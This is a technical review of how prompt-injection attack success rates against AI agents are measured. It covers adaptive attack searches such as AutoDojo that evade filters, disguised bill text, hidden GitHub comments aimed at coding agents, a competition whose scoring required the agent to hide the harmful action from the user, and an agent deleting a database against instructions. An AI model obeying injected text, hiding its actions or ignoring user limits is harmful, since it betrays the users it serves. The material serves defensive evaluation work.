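An agent's undefended rate depends on the attack, and it rises with the number of attempts the attacker gets. Gong and colleagues measured success rates of 2.4% and 19.2% on Claude Opus 5. Both rates allowed three attempts, and only the attacker's goal differed. The wording of the injection and the attacker's skill can change the rate even more.

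### Why static attacks lost credit

A static attack is a text or template written before the test and used unchanged, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target. Until 2025, most developers of defences tested only against static attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the twelve. The rates were above 95% against both markers around outside text and repetition of the user's request, and 96% against Meta SecAlign. Human attackers reached 100%. If 90% of attacks succeed against a defence, it can have lowered the success rate by at most ten percentage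 points, whatever the undefended rate was.

These attackers had unusual advantages. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could draw on the defence's internal scores, the agent's reasoning and advice from human experts. They attacked only defences based on prompt wording, training or filters, and none that restrict the agent's actions. So the study shows that those defences can be broken, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would break them.

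### AutoDojo's search

Ma and colleagues wanted an adaptive test that other people could repeat cheaply. Their program, AutoDojo, works on one place the attacker can write to (a bill, a hotel review) and one injected task at a time:

1. It tries several existing attack texts on the agent and lists them by number of successes.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the list, suggests why some texts worked and others didn't, and guesses what kind of defence is active.
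3. The same model writes one new text, usually by changing an entry on the list or combining two.
4. The program runs the agent with the new text on the user tasks that read that place, counts the hijacks, and adds the text to the list.
5. After six rounds of steps 2 to 4, it returns the new text with the most successes.

The attacker sees only the counts and never learns which defence is on. It can't tailor the text to one user's request, because the same text has to work on everyone who reads that bill or review.

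On DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, the static attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. PIGuard, a small classifier that deletes sentences it classifies as injections, reduced this to 0.0%. It also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo then searched for injections that work on the agent protected by PIGuard, and 8.2% of its attacks succeeded, a higher rate than the static attack achieved with no defence.

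A tester who saw only the static results would conclude that PIGuard stops everything. Comparing the static rate without PIGuard to the adaptive rate with it would be just as misleading, because PIGuard would then seem to make the agent less safe. The missing figure is the adaptive rate with PIGuard off. Ma and colleagues give all four figures in numbers for five other models, among them GPT-4o-mini:

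| Defence on GPT-4o-mini | User tasks done, no attack | ASR, static | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (also a small classifier) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (a language model that rewrites tool outputs) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent (rules on permitted tool calls) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT (holds the agent to a planned series of calls) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
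| ROPE (blocks sensitive values that come from outside text) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and CaMeL tie for first place under the static attack. Under AutoDojo, CaMeL stays at zero and PIGuard drops behind every defence in the table except DataFilter. The four that act on tool calls hold up much better than the three filters. (ROPE comes from a group that overlaps with AutoDojo's, although CaMeL and Progent do not.)

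In the top row, the adaptive attack surprisingly did worse than the static one on the undefended agent. Ma and colleagues explain that a blunt command works very well on an unprotected agent, while AutoDojo's subtler texts are somewhat less effective there. They also forbid the program to return one of its starting texts unchanged, so that the result shows what the search added. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better. Against such an attacker, PIGuard lowers the success rate from 58.6% to 28.0%, a relative reduction of 52%, whereas the static attack suggests a reduction of 100%.

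The label "adaptive" is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of runs against the target. The best had a success rate of 23.1% on the undefended agent, less than half the static attack's rate, and 5.7% against DataFilter, also below the static attack's rate. Two of the four train an attacking model and normally get far more runs. With their usual number of runs, both did better against nearly every defence.

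Small changes to the search had less effect. Against PIGuard, the success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Showing the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure lowered the rate to 23.4%, apparently because the model then wrote texts that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent. Each figure comes from a single pass over 389 cases. A difference of two percentage points is about eight cases, so only the larger differences are informative.

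### How much the user's request leaves open

The undefended rate also depends on what users ask for. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each relies on outside text. In fully specified tasks, the user gives the action and its details, such as changing an address to the one given. In others, the user gives the action but the details come from a document ("pay this bill"). In the most open tasks, the action itself comes from the document ("do everything on my to-do list").

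| GPT-4o-mini | Action left open | Details left open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence, static attack | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| PIGuard, static attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard, AutoDojo | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |

An agent that has to take its instructions from a document has less reason to distrust an additional instruction in it. Filters also struggle in these cases. In one successful attack, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker's text looks like part of the bill but gives different payment details. PIGuard lets this text through because no sentence in it reads as a command, and the agent pays the attacker.

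The column for open actions is rough because it covers only 24 attack cases built on four user tasks. The pattern also doesn't hold in one of the six environments Ma and colleagues tried, a set of everyday errands in which undefended GPT-4o-mini was hijacked in over 66% of cases of every kind. Still, the mix of cases affects any borrowed baseline. Only 6% of the AgentDojo cases they used leave the action open, so the benchmark's average would understate the risk for an assistant whose users mostly hand over a to-do list.

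### An adaptive attack that did worse than the static one

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent's checks on tool calls are deterministic, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can widen them as the agent reads new data. The researchers wrote an attack by hand to target the rule-writing model. It presents the harmful action as a routine step the user has already approved, in the hope that the rule-writing model will permit it.

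| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the mean rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. But Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. If the undefended agent also ignores most of these texts, the 2.6% reflects a weak attack and is almost no evidence about Progent. The test can't rule this out because it didn't include the adaptive attack with Progent off.

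The paper lists other limits. The experiments used one small Qwen model, one attack template and eight user tasks per environment. The same model wrote Progent's rules, which GPT-4o normally writes. The experiments left out the travel environment because the agent got stuck in long loops there. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the authors' company, LaunchSafe, builds products on this type of defence.

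The counts are also small. With nine injected tasks in Banking and five in Slack, the percentages correspond to 17 successes under the standard attack and 13 under the adaptive one over three repeats of the same cases, which is not a real difference. But AutoDojo also reports little difference for Progent on GPT-4o-mini (8.2% and 7.7%), and its search did succeed against other defences.

Workspace adds nothing to the comparison. In one run the researchers examined, the model read the injection and just answered the user's question. Leaving Workspace out would raise the undefended mean from 25.8% to 38.7% without changing Progent's relative effect, so the choice of environments alone can move a baseline by about 13 points.

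### Success after k attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send ten. Success after k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k tries works. If every try has the same chance p, and the tries are independent, then

success after k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that model, which is now several generations old, of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close, and 99% after a hundred, which is far too high.

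The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario i has its own chance pᵢ, the formula applies to each scenario separately and the overall rate is the average:

success after k = average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Attacks tend to succeed early on easy scenarios, and each scenario counts only once, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. For any k above 1, the average success rate within k attempts is therefore lower than the simple formula gives, unless all the scenarios are equally hard.

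A very crude version, in which the attack never succeeds in 37% of the scenarios and each attempt on the others succeeds with probability 7.5%, fits the series well. It predicts rates of 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite the same series as a failure probability that climbs towards certainty, but in this version the rate stops at 63%, and a thousand attempts would do no better than a hundred. If attacks on the hard scenarios have a small chance of success instead of none, the rate would keep rising. The three published figures are too few to show which description is right.

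Sources also disagree about what the series measured. Narisetty and colleagues describe it as a test of coding agents. The Decoder attributes it to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and Anthropic's system card for the model lists that benchmark under tool use, separately from coding, so the coding label is probably a mistake.

The number of attempts changes how good a defence looks. Suppose a defence cuts the chance of each attempt from 20% to 2%, and that all scenarios are equally hard:

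| Attempts | ASR, defence off | ASR, defence on | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 18 points | 90% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 18.3% | 71 points | 80% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 86.7% | 13 points | 13% |

The defence is equally good in every row. The absolute reduction looks modest with one attempt, and the defence looks nearly useless with a hundred because both attack success rates are close to 100%. The number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success is a steadier measure. It is about 3 without the defence and 34 with it.

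If the attempts don't build on one another, a tester can work out the result for a smaller k from one long batch. For a scenario with c successes in n attempts, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Three successes in 100 attempts give 27% for k = 10. This doesn't work for a search like AutoDojo's, where the sixth text depends on the first five. More attempts per scenario also don't replace more scenarios, and it is the number of scenarios that belongs in the earlier sample-size calculation.

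#### Tests that stop early

A defence can hold for hundreds of attempts and then fail suddenly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to extract three secrets from a model's system prompt, with ten attacks per round. The attacker was the user, so the test didn't cover indirect injection. After 25 rounds the undefended model had revealed everything, while the protected versions had leaked only partially at worst. Five defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist the attack then broke between rounds 39 and 277. Leak scores typically stayed near zero for a long time before jumping in a single round.

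A filter that searches the model's answer for text from the system prompt leaked nothing, alone or combined with the other defences, in 15,000 attacks. (Deep and colleagues work mainly for Swept AI, which sells testing tools, and they recommend those tools in the paper.)

They also compared three models without an added defence. The attack success rate reached 100% within 10 rounds against Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, but took 300 rounds to peak against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because each model attacked itself, Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have lasted longer either because it resists attacks well or because it is a weak attacker.

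### Rates in system cards

AI laboratories now publish the success rates of prompt injections in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It is hard to reuse these rates as baselines without knowing the attack surface, the number of attempts and which safeguards were active.

VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An undefended rate quoted for Opus 4.6 could therefore be anything from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the environment and the number of attempts.

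The last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks by only three.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) of 0% across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Some of the drop from Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten attempts to Opus 5's 2.0% is surely real, but its size is uncertain because the two figures may come from different sets of attacks.

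It is also unclear whether the Opus 5 figures describe an undefended agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that its evaluations generally include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. It contrasts the finished model with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, so the term may mean the model's safety training, separate filters, or both. It is safer to assume that the 0% and 2.0% figures come from a protected agent. A tester who used them as the undefended baseline could be counting the same protection in both arms of the comparison.

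### Stronger attackers

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) automates the search for better attacks on a larger scale, using 16 cooperating agents in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 texts on the target, for a total of up to 320 queries per scenario. The agents see the best texts found so far and leave notes for one another.

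The test has 100 scenarios. In each, the attacker wants a harmless tool call that has nothing to do with the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user books a tutor. Using harmless calls avoids most refusals based on harm. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

The table gives attack success rates, converted from the resistance rates that Kurakin and colleagues report for each model. They switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models and accessed the open models through hosting services.

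| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

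The stronger attacker raises every rate but hardly changes the order of the models. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash swap places, but a three-point gap is too small to rank them. The paper reports the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash twice, and the two figures differ by six points.

Changing the attacker affects the gaps between models much more than their order. Replacing one model with another can be treated as a defence. Replacing Gemini 3.6 Flash with 3.7 Flash lowers attack success by 62 points under the weak attacker, 28 under the strong one, and 5 when the strong one gets all its queries. Replacing 3.8 Flash with 4 Argon lowers it by 24, 53 and 56 points. The most informative attacker leaves the undefended rate well away from both 0% and 100%, and which attacker does this depends on the model.

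Testers can therefore use a strong model as the reference agent. Gemini 4 Argon's rate rises from 0% under the weak attacker to 34% under the strong one with 320 queries, which is high enough to measure a defence's effect clearly. Finding a better attacker takes more work than picking an older model, but the result applies to a model that people deploy.

Attacks succeeded much less often with Google's own filters on. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios and GLM-5.3 as the attacker. An existing open-source attack succeeded in 2 scenarios, and a version of their own attack succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. The difference between these results and 99% can't be attributed to the filters alone, because the scenarios, the attacker and the number of queries also changed.

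### What both arms of a test have to share

With a static attack, both arms should receive identical texts. The result then shows what the defence does to those texts, which is useful for finding faults or checking protection against attacks already in circulation. It doesn't show what happens once attackers notice the defence.

An adaptive attack should run a fresh search in each of the defended and undefended arms, with the same scenarios, attacking model, starting texts, feedback and number of queries. The blunt static text was the better attack with PIGuard off but useless with it on, so using any single text in both arms would have given a misleading result for one of them. Both searches should also be free to fall back on a starting text, since an attacker could do the same.

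A separate search is necessary whenever the defence changes which wording works, as filters, prompt instructions and defensive training all do. A fixed check on tool calls also needs one, because although it doesn't read the attacker's text, the attacker can still look for a route through the actions it permits. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the main attack they haven't tried. The wording stops mattering only with an obedient program, and then the tester should vary the calls instead.

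The tester should measure the same defence that the search runs against. To save money, Ma and colleagues used a cheaper model inside Progent and DRIFT during the search and GPT-4o in the final test. They note that the resulting rates are lower bounds, because an attacker who searched against the real configuration might do better.

When the attacker is a trained model, a low success rate with the defence on can mean that the training failed. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking model by rewarding it for each success. Against a strong defence, nearly every early attempt fails, and under ordinary training the model then settles on a few repetitive texts and stops exploring. An earlier method trains on defended and undefended targets together to provide more successes, but Yin and colleagues found it weaker on difficult benchmarks, possibly because different texts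 succeed against the two targets. *PISmith* instead encourages the model to keep exploring and gives extra weight to rare successes.

An attacker can also carry what it learns in one arm into the other. Kurakin and colleagues' agents can consult a store of strategies that worked before. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a store that was kept empty, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries. When the agents could add each success to the store and reuse it in later scenarios, they succeeded in 95%. If a tester ran the undefended arm first and kept the store, the defended arm would face a more experienced attacker. Each arm should start with its own copy of the same store and update only that copy.

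Benchmarks should measure the attacker's budget in queries to the agent, not in money or time. In Narisetty and colleagues' runs, the agent defended by Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended one, so an equal budget in dollars would have given the attacker far fewer tries against the defended agent.

Finally, the tester should run the winning text again before reporting its rate. Suppose a search tries 20 texts on ten cases each, and every text has a true success rate of 10%. There is a 77% chance that at least one text succeeds three or more times, giving it a measured rate of at least 30%. Fresh runs of the chosen text remove this bias, which distorts results most in the defended arm, where the true rate is usually low.

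## What undefended rates say about attacks in the real world

An undefended attack success rate (ASR) of 1% doesn't mean that one email in a hundred will hijack the agent once people use it, because hardly any real emails carry an attack. It also doesn't say how many people will be harmed, since some hijacks do no damage. A simple product links ASR to harm:

harmful incidents = inputs read × share that carry an attack × chance of a hijack × chance that the hijack does harm

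A benchmark estimates only the chance of a hijack, and only for attacks like its own. The other three factors depend on who uses the agent, what it reads and what it has permission to do. In these invented deployments, the ASR is 1% throughout:

| Deployment | Inputs per month | Share with an attack | Hijacks per month | Chance of harm | Harmful incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| assistant for one office | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.005 |
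| public support agent | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| the same support agent, with human approval of payments | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 2 |

The office can expect one harmful incident in about 17 years, and the support agent can expect 50 a month. A defence that halves the ASR would prevent 25 incidents a month at the support desk but only one every 33 years in the office. Requiring approval for payments would prevent more incidents at the support desk, 48 a month, even though it leaves the ASR at 1%.

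### The public competition of 2026

A large public competition shows how hard it is to apply a measured rate to real use. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models.

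Each scenario began partway through a conversation. The participant wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of an email, and the agent then had a single turn, in which it could call several tools. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a graphical interface. The results cover 37 scenarios, because the other four belonged to a pilot round.

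To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the injected instruction is to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored its final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the answer gave no hint of the injection or the harmful action. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

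This requirement lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed in about 53% of those cases, so its ASR is 8.5%. For an attacker who wants a file and doesn't mind being noticed, the relevant rate is about 16%.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and submit the attempt for judging only if it looked promising. With duplicates removed, there were 271,588 attempts (which the paper calls chats), 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

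ASR ranged widely between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now several generations old. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and advised on its design, but participants saw only anonymised model names, so they couldn't favour any company. Across all models, 4.8% of attempts succeeded in the scenarios with ordinary tools, 3.1% with graphical interfaces and 2.5% with coding agents.

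#### Why the rate is not an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an "upper bound" on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. They warn against reading the results as real-world attack frequencies because participants had unusual advantages. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their filters.

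These advantages do make an attempt more likely to succeed. But the published rate is an average over all attempts, including early experiments and bad ideas, and an attacker can reuse a text that has already worked. The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on every model (2,449 on models that can't process images):

| Model | ASR in the competition | ASR for the selected attacks |
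|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Even 2.5% is too low as a bound for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the selected attacks came from weaker models, and only 44 had originally succeeded on Opus. According to the paper, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when rerun on the model they came from. So an attacker who has one of those 44 attacks and can use it in the scenario it was written for has a chance of success far above 0.5%.

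Retries have a similar effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or some 320 per scenario, and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). They broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For an attacker with plenty of time and one particular goal, the share of scenarios broken is probably a better measure of risk than the share of attempts that succeeded.

#### Why it is not a forecast

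The competition doesn't predict how often deployed agents will be hijacked, because its attackers aren't typical. They competed for money, could retry freely, and chose which scenarios and anonymised models to attack. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. If they had spent more time repeating attacks on scenarios they had already broken, the ASR would have been higher with the same agents.

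The paper's confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. The interval for ordinary tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, is very narrow because it is calculated from a huge number of attempts, but many of those attempts were variations on one idea. In the selected set, one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A new group of 464 participants could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

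### Injections on the open web

Turning an ASR into a forecast also requires knowing the share of real inputs that carry an attack. In April 2026, Google reported a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each. A program searched for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Most of the raw matches came from articles about prompt injection that quoted attacks as examples, not from attempted attacks.

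The remaining injections were mostly unsophisticated. Many were pranks, such as hidden text that tells an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business over others, and some wanted to add helpful context to summaries. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attack it examined was unlikely to work. Google gives no counts for these categories, so we can't work out from its study what share were pranks or attempts to manipulate search results.

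Google also repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more injections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. Most importantly, the 32% refers only to attempts, because a scan of web pages can't show whether any agent read the injected text or followed it.

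The scan could have missed more serious attacks, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording. The security firm Forcepoint also looked for injections on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools.

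#### How common they are

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the counts that Google's post lacks. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 1 page in 124,000. They then used two services that scan internet servers to find more examples, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. One injection can have several purposes:

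| Purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| override instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17% |
| promote a product, person or website | 1,521 | 10% |
| extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |

The disruptive group includes 157 injections that try to run commands, such as deleting a database. These and the 13 injections aimed at secrets are the closest to what AgentDojo tests, and they appear on roughly 1% of the affected pages. If the mix is similar in Common Crawl alone, about one page in ten million carries such an attack.

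Repeated templates are weak evidence of organised attackers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of all injections, but site owners had placed most of the injections. One template appeared on 1,463 pages of two sites. A template can repeat because one owner adds a line to every page or because many owners copy the same line from a blog.

Many of these injections may never reach a model. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page, and an agent given only the page's text never receives them. The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

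Even if it obeyed 8% of injections, an agent reading random web pages would obey one only about every 1.5 million pages, usually resulting in a prank or a spoiled summary. But agents don't read random pages. A hiring assistant reads résumés, and a study that Nakibly and Babo cite in their work on GitHub found injections in about 1% of those. That is over a thousand times the rate for web pages, so a base rate measured in one place is of little use for estimating the rate in another.

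### Attacks on coding agents

An injection is more dangerous on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, than on an ordinary web page. Many projects there use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and these agents often hold passwords or can run commands. Anyone with an account can write a bug report for the agents to read.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. They confirmed 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Two-thirds were projects' messages to their own agents, and 43, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched, were attacks. Of these, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for an unrelated task, and 8 to fake its verdict on a report.

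The true number of attacks may be higher, because the search covered only hidden text and an attacker can also put an injection in visible text. But some of the 43 look like security research. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because the services can receive real secrets.

The researchers also replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text, none succeeded. The 19% figure is an ASR for attacks that people really posted, which benchmarks rarely provide. It isn't a rate of real hijacks, because the models and surrounding programs in the replay may differ from those the projects were running.

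### Reported incidents

A different approach is to start from known harm and look for the cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. After checking the reports against their sources, they kept 199 in which the agent's own action led to the outcome:

| Type of report | Incidents |
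|---|---|
| attack that researchers demonstrated on a product | 89 |
| real harm to users or others | 72 |
| incident during a company's own evaluation | 28 |
| attack campaign described in a threat report | 10 |

Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 incidents with real harm. Of those 72 incidents, 62 involved no attacker. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

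Injections may cause more than 3% of the harm, because victims can't report attacks they haven't noticed. A deleted database is obvious to its owner, but a successful injection may leave no sign in the agent's answer, as the competition's concealment rule required. The labels are also slightly uncertain. A language model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and agreed with them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases.

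The catalogue can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how much they read. The number of incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, which could reflect riskier agents, more agents or more reporting.

It does show that a lower ASR leaves much of the reported harm untouched. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran agents with five current models on them. In the incidents without an attacker, the agents caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs, depending on the model. A filter that looks for injected instructions can't prevent that harm. In the incidents where an agent had followed untrusted instructions, the range was 0% to 28%, and each model caused harm less often than it did without an attacker. The agents did no harm in the rebuilt incidents that included user confirmation or tracking of where data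 came from. A check on actions may therefore be worth more in practice than its effect on ASR suggests.

#### The missing measurement

None of these sources shows how often deployed agents are hijacked. The web and GitHub studies count attacks but don't record what agents did with them, and the incident catalogue counts harm but doesn't record how many inputs agents read. A search of research papers found no telemetry that combines the two counts, though companies that run agents may have it in their logs.

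Such telemetry would be hard to collect even with full access. If one input in 100,000 carries an attack, a random sample of a million inputs would contain about ten. People can't read that many inputs, so the company would use a detector to choose which to check, and the count would miss attacks that fool the detector.

### How rare attacks change the value of a defence

Suppose one input in 100,000 carries an attack, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it will flag about 1,000 clean ones and at most one attack. Even if the filter never misses an attack, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms will be false.

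Most attacks wouldn't have hijacked the agent anyway, so the cost of each prevented hijack also depends on the undefended ASR. This table assumes a filter that catches every attack and has 1% false alarms:

| Share of inputs with an attack | Clean inputs stopped per attack present | Per hijack prevented, if undefended ASR is 40% | Per hijack prevented, if undefended ASR is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
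| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 100 |

If each false alarm costs 50 cents of somebody's time, the filter in the top row pays for itself only when the average hijack costs more than $1,250 at a 40% ASR, or $50,000 at a 1% ASR. The same filter could therefore be worth its cost on an easily hijacked agent but not on a robust one, even though its catch rate and false alarm rate are the same on both.

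Nakibly and Babo ran into this problem in their own search. They used two language models to classify the hidden text. After they removed text copied from project templates, 1,019 items were still labelled "attack", and human reviewers confirmed 32 of them. The other 987 were false alarms, about 31 for each confirmed attack, even though they made up only about 7 in every million items scanned, far below a 1% false alarm rate. The models had also given 11 of the 43 real attacks a milder label.

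Most tests of defences are too small to detect a false alarm rate that matters at this scale. If 1 in 100,000 inputs is an attack, a filter needs a false alarm rate of 0.001% or less to raise no more than one false alarm per attack. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 300,000 clean inputs with no false alarms. Fokou's test of Parallax used 50 harmless calls.

The rarity of attacks also affects which benchmark results matter to an ordinary user. PromptGuard reduced task completion mainly when an injection was present, and few users would notice that loss if attacks were very rare. They would notice the detector that halved GPT-4o's benign utility, because it would affect their work every day.

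### Targeted attackers

A base rate describes the average input, but an attacker who wants a particular company's files doesn't choose a target at random. In the invented office, we expected one harmful incident in 17 years at the base rate. Suppose instead that somebody sends the assistant 100 malicious emails in a month. If each has a 1% chance of hijacking it and half of the hijacks do harm, there is a 39% chance of at least one harmful incident that month. This assumes the attempts are independent, which tends to overstate the risk.

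A filter that catches 90% of those emails would reduce the chance to about 5%. It would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a month, but that may be acceptable for an office with something worth stealing. The filter could catch fewer than 90% if the attacker revises the emails to get past it, as AutoDojo's search did with PIGuard.

The GitHub attacks show this kind of targeting. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a specific agent the project was running, and 9 named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's setup first. Nineteen targeted projects from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

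Four of the attacks hit one project, Google's Gemini CLI, between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's bug reports and proposed changes in a single sequence, and about 7,300 numbers separate the first of these attacks from the last. This puts the project's rate between one in 2,000 and one in 4,000, roughly a thousand times the GitHub-wide average of one in 3.3 million. The estimate is crude because there were so few attacks, but a maintainer of that project who relied on the average would badly underestimate the risk.

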